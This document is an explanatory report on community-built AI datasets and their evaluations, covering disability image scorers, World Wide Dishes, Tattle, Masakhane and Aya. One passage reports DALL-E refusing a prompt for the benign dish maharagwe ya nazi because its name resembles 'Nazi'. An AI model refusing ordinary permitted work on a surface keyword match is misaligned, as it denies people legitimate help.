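The main measure was Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. Consider every pair of images to which the lead gave different ratings, and suppose the scorer also ranks one image in each pair above the other. Then

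τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

If the scorer puts 75 of 100 pairs in the lead's order and 25 in the opposite order, τ is 0.50, whereas guessing would give about 0. The table compares the Community Scorers with existing measures.

| Method | Blind people, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (match between image and prompt) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
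| HPSv2 (general human preferences) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| VQ2 (questions and answers about the image) | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| CAIRE (cultural relevance) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LLaVAScore (rating by a multimodal model) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 without fine-tuning | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

With ties excluded, the Community Scorer ordered about 61% of pairs correctly for blind people in Kenya, 68% for people of short stature in Kenya and 75% for people with dwarfism in the United States. It had the highest correlation in every column. The result for blind people is still weak and only slightly better than CAIRE's.

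### How far the results support the claim

The paper's abstract claims that Community Scorers align "significantly better" with community ratings than other widely used measures do. The tests support this for Phi-4 without fine-tuning, which the scorers clearly beat in all three communities, but not for LLaVAScore, the best existing measure overall. The p-values against LLaVAScore were 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03, and none met the threshold of about 0.017, which the researchers set by dividing 0.05 by the number of comparisons. All three differences favour the Community Scorers, so a real advantage is plausible, but about 100 test images per community are too few to establish it.

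Phi-4 without fine-tuning is also a weak baseline, because it is a small model and its prompt described the community and the rating scale but included no rated examples. The researchers did not test a leading large model with the organisation's themes and a few dozen rated images in its prompt. The experiment shows that a small model learned something about a lead's preferences from about 210 training ratings, but not whether fine-tuning is the best way to use those ratings. The researchers say that finding the best scorer was not their aim.

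Inconsistency in the ratings limits how well any scorer can do. Six months after the first round, the lead for blind people rated some of the images again. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The lead's agreement with the earlier ratings was 0.54. The Community Scorer's agreement with the lead on the test images was 0.24, so the scorer could still improve.

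In several cases, the lead had become stricter and noticed blindfolds or implausible guide dogs missed the first time. The scorer had therefore been trained on some ratings that were higher than those the lead would later give the same pictures.

The scorer for people of short stature in Kenya did slightly better than the American one on this second measure (0.46 against 0.44) but had a lower rank correlation, so which of the two dwarfism scorers did better depends on the measure.

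The researchers also tested the scorers as filters that kept only images with a predicted rating of at least 4. Phi-4 without fine-tuning let through 95–100% of both the good images, which the leads had rated 4 or 5, and the bad ones, which they had rated 1 or 2. The Community Scorers let through 69–90% of the good images and 20–50% of the bad ones. If a generator produced 50 good images and 50 bad ones, a filter at the worse end of both ranges would keep about 35 good images and 25 bad ones, so 42% of the remaining images would be bad. At the better end, it would keep 45 good and 10 bad, so 18% would be bad.

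That is a useful improvement, although the comparison was with a filter that rejected almost nothing. The percentages also cover only images left after the researchers had checked them and tried to remove the most offensive ones, such as a person with dwarfism shown as an elf, to spare the leads from seeing them. The researchers warn that nobody has validated the scorers for detecting extreme harms, so anyone using one as a filter would need another safeguard for the worst images.

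A filter can only choose among pictures a generator has already made, so it cannot help if the generator never draws a Braille notetaker correctly. The researchers have not yet used the libraries or ratings to improve a generator, and Thieme and colleagues leave the best way to do so to future work.

### One voice for thousands of members

Each scorer learned from a single person. The researchers defend this using Steve Coyne's distinction between annotators who provide evidence of what people think and annotators who have authority to speak for a group. The leads had that authority. They had spent three months discussing photographs with members, and their organisations already had ways of making decisions together. Anonymous raters would have lacked both the preparation and the authority, and an outside company would have decided whose opinions to count.

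Averaging many members' scores can also misrepresent their opinions. If half the members would give a picture of a blind farmer 5 and the other half would give it 1, the average is 3, or "neutral", which is nobody's opinion. A lead who gives it 5, perhaps after hearing the objections, at least expresses a view that some members hold. But the scorer receives only the 5, with no record of the disagreement.

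Such disputes are likely. Participants in the rubric workshops were split on a third of the images, even though each workshop concerned only two familiar objects. For *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) interviewed the three leads about how their organisations make decisions. The American lead described a serious conflict after the organisation expressed support for Black Lives Matter. Members filed complaints, and the organisation put some of them on probation and cut ties with a company that sold accessibility products. The lead also said that long-standing members have more influence and that places on the annual conference committee depend on personal connections. An organisation's official view may therefore reflect the opinions of its best-connected members.

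Two of the three leads belonged to the disability community they represented. This strengthens their claim to speak from experience, though it does not guarantee that others in the community share their opinions.

The tests could not show whether a lead's ratings differed from those of other members, because the same lead supplied both the training and test ratings. A correlation of 0.50 shows that the scorer predicts one person's ratings fairly well. To find out whether it predicts the community's ratings, the researchers could ask 20 or 30 members, including some from the missing groups, to rate the same test images independently. If most of them agreed with the lead, it would be reasonable to rely on a single rater. If ratings differed between groups, such as urban and rural members, the organisation could train separate scorers or mark the disputed images.

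Relying on one authorised representative is easier to justify for the photo libraries than for the scoring. If members disagree about rural life, a lead can include photographs of both city and countryside, as the Kenyan lead did, but a scorer can't represent both views in a single rating from 1 to 5.

### Terms for using the photographs

Unlike ORBIT's contributors, the organisations wrote their own conditions for the public use of their material. Choksi and colleagues gave the leads a 90-minute class on copyright, then spent an hour guiding each of them through a worksheet. They call the result a modular licence, which adds clauses the organisation chooses to a standard base.

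The leads could start from either of two Creative Commons licences. CC0 lets anyone do anything with the material. CC BY-SA also allows copying, alteration and commercial use, but users must credit the source and release any altered version on the same terms. All three leads chose CC BY-SA because they associated it with more ownership and control. They then added restrictions that reflected their organisations' experience.

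The organisation for blind people allowed the photographs to be used for research, AI training and accessibility work, but prohibited altering them. It also prohibited defamation, pornography, surveillance, use without credit and claims to exclusive ownership of works derived from the photographs. The lead was particularly worried about children's pictures on social media, because people had turned images of disabled people into jokes.

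The Kenyan organisation for people of short stature was more open. It allowed use in the media, research, education and AI development, and considered allowing commercial use under suitable conditions. It prohibited defamation, pornography, surveillance (including facial recognition and military or police use), stigmatising content, discriminatory profiling, invasion of privacy and attempts to identify the people shown.

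The American organisation prohibited use by the media, for-profit companies, and the pharmaceutical and entertainment industries. It had long refused to help market drugs or corrective treatments for dwarfism, and it wrote in its licence, "we do not wish to be altered or changed". The entertainment ban covers wrestling, circus acts and costumed characters that perpetuate stereotypes. A single licence for all people with dwarfism could not have satisfied both this organisation and its Kenyan counterpart.

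CC BY-SA allows alteration and commercial use, so a user who recognises the name might assume permissions that these additions withdraw. The blind organisation's licence allows AI training but forbids modification, and it is unclear how this applies to a generator that learns from the photographs and then produces altered versions of similar scenes. The American ban on for-profit use, read literally, also excludes the companies that make the leading image generators, unless they get separate permission. The ban protects members from exploitation but could keep their photographs out of the models where they are most needed.

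The leads worried most about enforcement. The lead for blind people asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that users would respect them, and whether the organisation or Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, would have to watch for violations. The American lead asked who would act if someone misused members' photographs. Small charities have little money for monitoring or lawsuits, and someone who breaks the terms may live under another country's laws. A photograph can also be hard to trace once a model has trained on it.

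Choksi and colleagues accept that a licence cannot prevent misuse and recommend that hosting websites help communities record access, report violations and have material taken down. The organisations can already decide who may download their libraries from Hugging Face. This lets them refuse suspicious requests, but they have no control over copies that approved users pass on.

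## World Wide Dishes: food described by the people who eat it

In April 2024, volunteers around the world described dishes from their own cultures on a website called World Wide Dishes. The project was open to any adult and paid nobody, whereas the disability organisations in Kenya and the United States had contracts and funding for their photographs. Hall and colleagues, who ran World Wide Dishes with the support of a student society at Oxford, class it as bottom-up collection.

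Tejumade Afonja, one of the organisers, told CISPA, a German research centre, that the team wanted to study cultural bias in generated images and chose food because it is "a universal language". Food also makes it easy to see where a dataset has lost detail. WorldCuisines, a large dataset built from Wikipedia, assigns a single "pottage" entry to eight African countries, although each has its own version with different ingredients.

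*The World Wide Recipe* (Magomere, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) examines this WorldCuisines entry more closely. In Nigeria, pottage is a category, like soup, and contributors to World Wide Dishes supplied three kinds: adalu (made with beans and corn), úkwà and akìdì. The picture attached to the WorldCuisines entry showed potato pottage with truffle, which is not Nigerian. WorldCuisines lists ten kinds of Italian stuffed pasta by name.

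### How the volunteers shaped the form

Siobhan Mackenzie Hall, a South African researcher at Oxford, started the project in October 2023 and invited people who already ran AI groups in African countries to lead it jointly. Contributors described dishes and commented on other people's entries. Community ambassadors, a role borrowed from the Aya project, did the same and also recruited people from their own region, helped them with the form and checked what they sent. The twelve organisers did all of this and ran the website and database. Hall and colleagues count 162 contributors and ambassadors, while Magomere and colleagues give 201 contributors.

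The form had fields for a photograph, the dish's name in a local language, the region and cultural group it belongs to, its ingredients and the occasions when people eat it. Community members proposed some of the fields in focus groups before collection began, including the time of day and the utensils, which the organisers say they would not have known to ask about.

Ambassadors also asked for a website that worked on phones and over slow 2G connections, and 62% of contributors used a phone. Where people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo could not get online, an ambassador filled in the form for them. An Oxford ethics committee had approved the consent form, but people could translate it without understanding it, partly because of terms such as "cookies". The organisers therefore put a short summary in front of it.

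By the end of the month-long campaign, the dataset had 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages and 372 images. Only 71 of the images were contributors' own photographs. The other 301 had open licences, and the organisers found many of them online, so the descriptions are more original than the pictures. Magomere and colleagues could not find 462 of the dish names, or 60%, in WorldCuisines. That figure is rough because their search missed alternative spellings. Dishes absent from WorldCuisines may also appear elsewhere on the web.

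### A few people behind many dishes

A public leaderboard ranked countries by the number of dishes submitted. It also recorded how many people had supplied them.

| Country | Dishes | Contributors | Dishes per contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 103 | 22 | 4.7 |
| Kenya | 87 | 21 | 4.1 |
| Algeria | 85 | 4 | 21.3 |
| South Africa | 82 | 15 | 5.5 |
| India | 62 | 14 | 4.4 |
| Philippines | 33 | 1 | 33.0 |

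The organisers later merged duplicates, which reduced Nigeria's total to 88 but left the others almost unchanged. The data on the Philippines still comes from one person.

World Wide Dishes also has a long tail, but with different countries in it. It has 512 dishes from Africa, 11 from South America and 3 from Oceania. Thailand, Türkiye, Vietnam and Peru have one each. Countries where fewer people use the internet tend to have more dishes in World Wide Dishes and fewer in WorldCuisines. Magomere and colleagues call their dataset "acceptably skewed" because they set out to reach places that web-scraped data cover poorly.

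Country totals also hide gaps within countries. India looks well covered, but the dataset has 48 dish names in Malayalam, the main language of Kerala, and only four in Hindi. During the campaign, a Nigerian organiser noticed that the Hausa, one of the country's three largest ethnic groups, were under-represented, and asked a Hausa acquaintance to share the website.

The country and language totals are also slightly too high. The country list includes both "Ivory Coast" and "Côte d'Ivoire", and the 131 language labels include "Unknown" and "Indian".

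### What language models knew about the dishes

Magomere and colleagues used the descriptions to test GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They first gave each model only a dish's local name and asked which country the dish came from. They then supplied the country and asked for the time of day, type of meal, utensils and ingredients.

They scored these four answers by dividing the number of items in both the model's list and the contributor's by the number of different items across the two lists. If a contributor ticked lunch and dinner and the model gave dinner and snack, the lists share one item out of three, so the score is 33%. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5, with simple accuracy in the first row.

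| Question | Africa (512 dishes) | Asia (172) | Europe (58) | North America (39) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 61.0% | 95.6% | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| Time of day | 50.7% | 52.0% | 57.9% | 55.3% |
| Type of meal | 39.0% | 46.3% | 57.4% | 52.4% |
| Utensils | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.9% | 58.1% |
| Ingredients | 34.4% | 40.4% | 31.8% | 40.8% |

The gap was widest for the country of origin and almost disappeared for the time of day. For ingredients, GPT-3.5 did worst on European dishes. The larger Llama model, with almost nine times as many parameters, named the right country for 50.2% of African dishes, compared with 45.2% for the smaller one.

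Some of the gap probably comes from the choice of dishes. A country with one entry will probably be represented by a famous dish, whereas four Algerians who submit 85 dishes will include food that few outsiders have heard of. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether models neglect African food in general or these dishes are just obscure. The test also treats each contributor's answer as the correct one, although the organisers had decided not to impose a single correct account of any dish. A model could lose the point for naming a neighbouring country where people eat the same dish.

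Sometimes a model responded that a dish did not exist. The smaller Llama model labelled the Algerian dish aliwa tizalfawen "fictional" and then produced a made-up recipe with lamb, dates and apricots. Magomere and colleagues counted few such responses, though they describe them as "shockingly prominent". The larger Llama model gave them for about six of the 512 African dishes and two of the 58 European ones. GPT-3.5 more often responded that it had no information, doing so for 6.2% of African dishes and 0.2% of Asian ones.

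### What image generators drew

For the second test, the researchers chose 30 dishes from each of five African countries and 30 from the United States. Three image generators made five pictures of each dish from a plain prompt containing its local name and country. Fifty-two volunteers then judged pictures of food from their own country. The table gives the share of pictures that they accepted as the right dish.

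| Country | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 5.1% | 28.8% | 9.5% |
| Cameroon | 19.0% | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Kenya | 22.8% | 39.3% | 16.2% |
| Nigeria | 18.0% | 15.6% | 4.4% |
| South Africa | 31.9% | 54.1% | 16.4% |
| United States | 76.9% | 83.2% | 41.6% |

Each generator's lowest American score was well above its highest African score. Language may explain part of the gap, since many American dishes have English names that describe the food, while the African names were often in languages that were rare in the generators' training data.

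According to the reviewers, generators tended to produce a generic stew with random vegetables when they had no picture of the dish to work from. The Nigerian okra soup ila alasepo appeared as raw okra, and mashonza, a South African stew of mopane worms, appeared as a bowl of worms. African food was often shown in rough clay bowls with vaguely "African" patterns, regardless of how people really serve it. DALL-E also refused some prompts, including one for maharagwe ya nazi, an East African dish of kidney beans in coconut milk whose last word is spelled like the English word "Nazi".

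Reviewers called 31.5% of the Nigerian pictures disturbing, compared with 3.1% of the American ones. Only four people reviewed the Nigerian set, so the figure depends heavily on what those four found disturbing. The organisers had not expected this reaction, and offered support and warnings only after reviewers reported distress.

Magomere and colleagues also tried to automate the review, with less convincing results. They used a multimodal model to answer questions about the pictures, and it classified most of the plates as ceramic. "Clay" was a separate option, but a clay bowl is also ceramic, so the question was poorly suited to detecting the stereotype that reviewers had noticed.

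The other method used CLIP to compare each picture with flattering words such as "fancy" and unflattering ones such as "greasy". The score should be the picture's average similarity to the flattering words minus its average similarity to the unflattering ones. But the published formula makes the second number negative before subtracting it, which adds it instead. A picture with similarities of 0.25 and 0.20 would then score 0.45 instead of 0.05, and looking greasy would raise a dish's score. If the code follows the formula, the scores do not measure what they are meant to. North American food also scored on the negative side, along with African food, although the human reviewers had found the American pictures mostly accurate.

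All six systems date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are a record of that period and not a description of current models.

The researchers used World Wide Dishes only to test models, as they had told contributors on the consent page. The terms of use allow developers to fine-tune models on the data with care, but the experiments did not test whether this would help. A contributor could therefore benefit only if a developer saw the models' failures and chose to correct them.

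### The ambassadors' work

Hall and colleagues argue that papers about new datasets usually leave out the labour of collecting them, and they devote most of their own paper to what the ambassadors did. Much of the ambassadors' work was building trust. Posts on social media brought in few dishes, so ambassadors wrote to people one at a time. One ambassador had organised free AI classes in Lagos for more than six years and thought this record reassured people that nobody was taking advantage of them. Some ambassadors hesitated to make requests because they were asking friends and relatives to work unpaid.

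The organisers also had to make it possible for people to take part. Contributors often uploaded pictures from the web that the project had no right to publish, so ambassadors and organisers held regular sessions to explain image licences and complete entries with them. The organisers still had to delete every image whose licence they could not confirm, and they regret losing some cultural knowledge as a result. They had planned to communicate through mailing lists and social media, but contributors asked for WhatsApp groups. The organisers agreed, although it meant answering questions on their personal phones.

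The third kind of work was interpreting local customs and values. An Egyptian ambassador timed requests for Ramadan and Eid al-Fitr, when families cook dishes they do not make at other times. Ambassadors elsewhere explained that dishes with the same name might contain cassava in one region and maize meal in another, which is why the form asked for ingredients separately.

Many contributors did not know the answers themselves. One Cameroonian found little online about a dish from childhood and asked their mother and grandmother. A single entry may therefore have taken several people's unpaid time, and the count of contributors may not include the relatives who knew most.

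This account comes almost entirely from the organisers. Nine of them, all also ambassadors, recorded or wrote down their reflections several months after the campaign. Contributors' experiences appear mainly as the ambassadors remembered them. People who found the process tiresome, or who declined to take part, might describe it differently.

### Who gains from a better model

In *Provocation*, a short paper for a 2024 workshop, Dalal, Hall and Johnson raise a more basic objection by asking whether people gain anything when a model represents them better. They imagine Thuy, a Vietnamese activist whom a technology company pays once to label photographs of Vietnamese objects. The company's image generator improves and is put behind a paywall. Thuy's community must now pay for a product that its knowledge made possible, and its members need a reliable internet connection to use it.

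Thuy might still benefit indirectly if advertisers and publishers began to show Vietnamese life accurately. Dalal and colleagues doubt this would change much by itself, because media research has found that visibility does not automatically bring money or political power. Accuracy can also do harm. A textbook publisher that once hired Vietnamese advisers may decide it no longer needs them, and people who want to impersonate or degrade members of the community get a better tool.

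The case is hypothetical and assumes an unfavourable outcome at most steps. For example, a free or open model would remove the paywall, and some users would surely value a generator that draws their food correctly. Dalal and colleagues want researchers to tell people what any benefit depends on before asking for their help, but they do not conclude that communities should refuse to take part.

World Wide Dishes avoids some of these problems because its data are public and no company owns them. But its contributors did worse than Thuy in other respects, because they were not paid and have little control over what happens to their data. The upload form asked them to allow non-commercial research use of their photographs, but the project describes the dataset as available under CC BY, a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use by anyone who gives credit.

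Hall and colleagues treat this as part of a wider criticism of participation in AI, citing *Power to the People?*, a 2022 paper by Abeba Birhane and colleagues. The people who design a system often gain most when it improves. Magomere and colleagues cite the same paper when they acknowledge that projects like theirs can extract valuable data from people who then have little say over its use.

The organisers accept much of this. They say they wanted to pay contributors but had no funding, and that sending money to so many countries would have been difficult. They told volunteers in advance how much work was involved and how the data would be used, thanked by name everyone who agreed to be named, and made some of the most committed ambassadors co-authors. They also warn that better data will not undo centuries of discrimination.

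The organisers are less comfortable about why people took part. Most contributions came from Africa, and they wondered whether this reflected ubuntu, an ethic of shared humanity, or a fear of being left out of AI yet again. Ambassadors had encouraged that fear by showing people how badly existing systems handled their food. The demonstrations were accurate, but they made it harder to refuse, which Hall and colleagues call an ethical dilemma they have not resolved.

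### What payment leaves unsettled

Tattle, an Indian organisation, builds datasets about online abuse with people who have experienced it or work with victims, and has tried to pay them properly. Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026), in *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, describe two of its projects, which Chandhiramowuli followed for eight months and helped to run. One is a list of more than 650 abusive terms in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. For the other, 23 people, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, wrote prompts in Hindi to test whether chatbots respond safely to hate and sexual violence.

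Contributors to the Hindi project received 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the usual rate for data work in India. When money was left over, Tattle shared it among them. Still, one past contributor turned the project down because the fee was too low. The funder accepted the proposal only as a pilot, and Tattle concluded that it was unlikely to get funding for larger datasets at these rates.

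Fair pay may be more affordable for small projects. If each dish took half an hour to describe, paying for all 765 at Tattle's rate would have cost World Wide Dishes about $5,200. The team spent about $730 on OpenAI's models over the whole project.

Paying contributors did not determine who should control the data. Tattle wanted contributors to help decide whether social media companies could use the list of abusive terms and on what conditions. Most contributors interviewed preferred to leave these decisions to Tattle. Some faced physical violence in their work and did not consider online abuse their most urgent problem. One contributor thought it unfair to give the list to wealthy platforms for free, but would accept that if it protected even a few people. Only one pressed for stronger control over the licence.

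Chandhiramowuli and colleagues argue that including people in a dataset does not repair the harm they have suffered. Repair would require giving them the power to hold companies to account, which neither a better list of slurs nor a fair hourly rate does. The argument is persuasive within its limits, but no dataset project can provide that power by itself. The argument also fits poorly with the interviews, in which most contributors cared more about getting the list into use than about governing it.

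## Translation and instruction data written by speakers: Masakhane and Aya

World Wide Dishes used its contributors' knowledge only to test models. Two other bottom-up projects, Masakhane and Aya, produced text that researchers also used for training, so they offer some evidence of how much a model gains from data written by speakers.

### How Masakhane began

Masakhane is an online network of people who build language technology for African languages. It began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, a machine learning school. According to *Masakhane* (2020), its goals were to connect African researchers, build datasets and tools, and find out how a scattered group can do research together.

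*Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (∀, Nekoto and colleagues, 2020) describes Masakhane's first year. (The symbol ∀, "for all" in logic, stands for the whole community in the author list.) Africa has 2,144 living languages, but in 2018 only five of the 2,695 affiliations at the five major conferences on language technology were African. There was also little text to train on. In May 2020, Wikipedia had 2,219 articles in isiZulu, which has about 28 million speakers, and none in Luo, which has about four million.

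To build a translation system, content creators write text, translators translate it, curators choose what goes into a dataset, technologists train the model, and evaluators judge the results. In earlier projects, the curators and evaluators often did not speak the language, so they could not tell whether a translation matched the original sentence.

Anyone could join Masakhane without qualifications, and people could move between roles. Someone who wanted to translate school materials could follow a tutorial and train a model on Google Colab, a service that runs programs through a web browser. Researchers from other continents mentored participants and learned about the languages in return. More than 400 people from at least 20 countries joined within a year.

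Some participants created new text. A Nigerian group translated its own writing, including religious stories and undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian participant held sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about clothing, songs and prayers. A translator at South Africa's parliament helped the network obtain parliamentary texts that were public but hard to access.

Thirty-three participants also published 46 benchmarks for translation from English into 39 African languages, which they chose themselves. Each benchmark consists of a trained model and a test score that later researchers could try to beat. But most of the training text came from JW300, an existing collection of translations that the Jehovah's Witnesses had produced for missionary work and published on their website.

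### What speakers found when they corrected the translations

Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which compares a model's output with a reference translation. It uses the proportion of the output's single words that also appear in the reference (p₁), and the same proportion for runs of two, three and four words (p₂, p₃ and p₄):

BLEU = 100 × b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼,

where b is 1 unless the output is too short. Suppose the reference is "The nurse opened the clinic early today" and the model writes "late" instead of "early". The proportions are 6/7, 4/6, 3/5 and 2/4, and the score is 64. That is a very high score for a translation with the wrong meaning, so a speaker's judgement is important.

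Eleven Masakhane members volunteered to check the models, often with help from family or friends. In ten days they corrected 707 translations of a COVID-19 survey and of TED talks, in nine languages. The table compares each model's score on its original benchmark with its BLEU score against the corrected versions.

| Language | Training sentences | Original benchmark | Corrected COVID-19 survey | Corrected TED talks |
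|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 0.3 | – |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.3 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.1 | 15.4 | – |
| Luo | 136,459 | 34.3 | – | 7.9 |
| Hausa | 333,845 | 41.1 | 27.0 | 20.4 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 | 49.2 |
| Shona | 712,455 | 30.8 | 31.3 | – |
| Swahili | 875,558 | 48.9 | – | 60.5 |

A corrected translation keeps whatever the evaluator found acceptable, so these scores should be generous. A score of 0.3 for Dendi means the evaluator rewrote almost everything. The benchmark scores badly overstated how well the Dendi, Pidgin and Luo models would work outside religious text. ∀ and colleagues name Yoruba as the only exception, but the Shona and Swahili scores did not fall either.

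Igbo and Yoruba had similar amounts of training text and similar benchmark scores, yet Igbo scored 11.9 in the survey and Yoruba scored 85.9. ∀ and colleagues attribute the gap to Igbo's many dialects, since the evaluator had to choose one and correct everything else. Differences in the evaluators' strictness may also have contributed. The two evaluators for Hausa, the only language with more than one, agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.56).

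### A few thousand news sentences

Adelani, Alabi and colleagues (2022) then tested whether a small set of better-chosen translations would help. Their paper, *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!*, used news in 16 African languages, each with at least a million speakers. Many of the researchers belonged to Masakhane.

Suitable news translations already existed for five of the languages. For each of the other 11, native speakers picked articles on varied topics from local news websites in English or French. Professional translators then translated 5,000 to 8,000 sentences over one to four months, and other native speakers checked the results. Everyone was paid through a grant from the Lacuna Fund, whose founders include the Rockefeller Foundation and Google's charitable arm. The experiment therefore measures the value of careful selection and paid translation, not of volunteer writing.

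After setting some sentences aside for testing, the researchers had between 2,000 and 7,000 training sentences for every language except Swahili, which had about 31,000. They used them to fine-tune several pre-trained models. M2M-100, a translation model for 100 languages, performed best. The table gives its BLEU scores for translation from English or French into 12 of the 16 languages. A dash means that M2M-100 had not been trained on the language before this fine-tuning.

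| Language | News sentences for fine-tuning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setswana | 2,100 | 1.1 | 24.7 |
| Igbo | 6,998 | 2.8 | 24.7 |
| isiZulu | 3,500 | 5.6 | 21.0 |
| Hausa | 3,098 | 0.4 | 16.0 |
| Yoruba | 6,644 | 2.1 | 12.8 |
| Wolof | 3,360 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| Swahili | 30,782 | 20.1 | 26.7 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 4,790 | – | 33.9 |
| Bambara | 3,302 | – | 22.7 |
| Fon | 2,637 | – | 7.1 |
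| Ghomálá' | 2,232 | – | 2.9 |
| Mossi | 2,287 | – | 1.0 |

Training on 2,100 sentences turned an almost useless Setswana system into one that scored nearly as well as the Swahili system, but a similar number barely improved the Mossi system. M2M-100 had already trained on some Setswana and no Mossi, which probably explains part of the difference, but Bambara was also new to the model and its system scored 22.7. Pidgin was easier to translate because it is based on English.

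BLEU scores are only roughly comparable between languages. An isiZulu word can contain several grammatical parts, and BLEU counts the whole word as wrong if one part is wrong. The fine-tuned model scored 21.0 BLEU translating into isiZulu and 37.8 translating out of it. On ChrF, which compares characters instead of words, the scores were much closer, at 51.2 and 55.5.

### Choosing text or adding more of it

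Adelani and colleagues also compared the news sentences with a much larger supply of religious text, from 8,000 sentences for Ghomálá' to 872,000 for Swahili. M2M-100 averaged 15.4 across the 16 languages when fine-tuned on news alone, and 15.2 when all the religious text was mixed in. Adding text on a different subject gave no overall benefit, although it did help in Setswana.

Training on the full mixture and then again on news alone raised the average to 16.7. Religious text could therefore teach a model something about a language, as long as the last stage of training used the kind of text people wanted translated.

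Models trained only on religious text scored 59% to 96% lower on news than on religious text. Some of their errors reflected the vocabulary of that training text. One Bambara sentence meant that a political transition rested on three pillars, but the model's French translation said that the power of the middle rested on three grasshoppers. In a sentence translated from Luganda, "novel" became "scroll".

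The news sentences were not enough by themselves either. A model trained from scratch on both the news and the religious text averaged 11.1 at best. In the three languages that the researchers examined more closely (Bambara, Igbo and Swahili), fine-tuning M2M-100 on about 2,500 news sentences was enough to beat such a model. The small set worked because M2M-100 had already been pre-trained on a large scale, as had CLIP when five photographs helped it to recognise a cane.

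Some of the gain probably came from training and testing on sentences from the same news sources. To check, Adelani and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on Wikipedia text, using a variant of BLEU. Scores rose from 2.8 to 19.9 for translation into Igbo and from 3.3 to 19.2 for isiZulu, but only from 2.6 to 4.0 for Hausa. The Hausa training sentences came from an older corpus named after Ali Khamenei, the Iranian leader, which may have been a narrow source.

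### What web data had already done for Swahili

Swahili shows how well a model can translate using data scraped without any help from the community. M2M-100 had access to 2.4 million Swahili sentence pairs extracted from the web by software. Every other African language except Afrikaans had at most 600,000 pairs, and those were of lower quality. The model scored 20.1 in Swahili before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the largest set of news translations in the study added only 6.6 points, while Setswana gained 23.6 points from less than a tenth as many sentences.

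How much a few thousand translations help therefore depends on what a model has already learned. They are likely to help less as a language's web data improve, and they may also help little when the model has almost nothing to build on. After fine-tuning, nine of the 16 languages still scored below 15. Mossi, Ghomálá', Ewe, Fon and Twi scored below 10, although together they have more than 25 million speakers.

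These models had only about 400 to 600 million parameters and date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores do not show how well current systems translate the same languages. The finding about choosing text should stay relevant for longer, since a larger model can also learn the wrong vocabulary from poorly chosen text.

The researchers have since extended the collection to 21 languages, according to *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), a thesis that includes this work. Adelani and colleagues had planned to add Amharic, Chichewa, Kinyarwanda, Shona and isiXhosa.

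### How volunteers wrote instructions for Aya

Chatbots also need instruction data, which pair a request (the prompt) with a good answer (the completion). Developers use these data to fine-tune a model that can continue a text. Nearly all instruction data were in English when Cohere For AI, the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere, started the Aya project. For the project, 2,997 people from 119 countries registered to write and edit examples in their own languages (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024, *Aya Dataset*).

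Contributors used a website, which also worked on phones, to write new prompts and answers, improve existing pairs or rate other people's work. They were unpaid, but they earned points on a leaderboard, and the organisers sent gifts to committed volunteers. Some contributors wrote examples with their grandparents. The Telugu group included as many poems as it could find in Sathakam, a traditional form taught in schools.

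The finished dataset has 204,114 pairs in 65 languages. Volunteers wrote 138,844 of these from scratch. The other 65,270 are edited versions of existing pairs, including 43,641 revisions of pairs that Aya volunteers had written. The dataset keeps both the original and the revision if they differ by at least five characters, so some examples appear in the total more than once.

### The human-written part of 513 million

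Descriptions of Aya often give much larger figures. Hall and colleagues, for example, write that collaborators in 119 countries created a dataset of 513 million instances. That is the size of the Aya Collection, which consists mostly of older datasets that the project converted or translated automatically. It excludes the 204,114 pairs that volunteers wrote or edited, as Singh and colleagues explain in a footnote. The collection has about 2,500 instances for each of those pairs.

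The project produced these in two ways. The first was to apply templates to 44 existing datasets. For example, if a dataset has 100,000 news articles with headlines, a volunteer writes one sentence, such as "Write a headline for this article", and software attaches it to every article, which makes 100,000 instruction pairs. Volunteers wrote templates in many languages, so speakers shaped this part of the data but did not write the individual pairs.

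The other method was machine translation. A model called NLLB translated 19 datasets from English into 101 languages. This greatly increased the number of examples in rare languages but introduced errors. One English prompt asked whether "bleak" or "weary" was a species of fish. NLLB translated "bleak" into Spanish as an adjective meaning "discouraged", so the question no longer had an answer. NLLB's scores across languages ranged from 10.9 to 69.6 on a character-based scale of 0 to 100, so the languages it translated less accurately received lower-quality training data.

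Contributors also rated samples from each source and approved of about 81% of the pairs that Aya volunteers wrote, compared with about 50% of those from xP3, an older templated collection. The raters belonged to the same project as the writers, which may have made them more generous.

### Who wrote for each language

In the human-written part, Malagasy has the most pairs, with 14,597, or 7% of the total, while English, usually the largest language, has about 2%. Asian languages received 58.8% of all contributions and African languages 27.4%. Languages with few existing resources make up 56% of the human-written pairs that Cohere later used for training, compared with 5% of the pairs made from Aya's templates.

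The dataset still has a long tail. Kurdish has 79 pairs, the fewest of any language included, and the organisers left out every language with fewer than 50. The median language had 15 contributors. In 12 languages, five people or fewer wrote everything. IsiZulu and Sindhi had only one contributor each, so the model's examples in each of those two languages reflect one person's idea of a normal way to answer a question.

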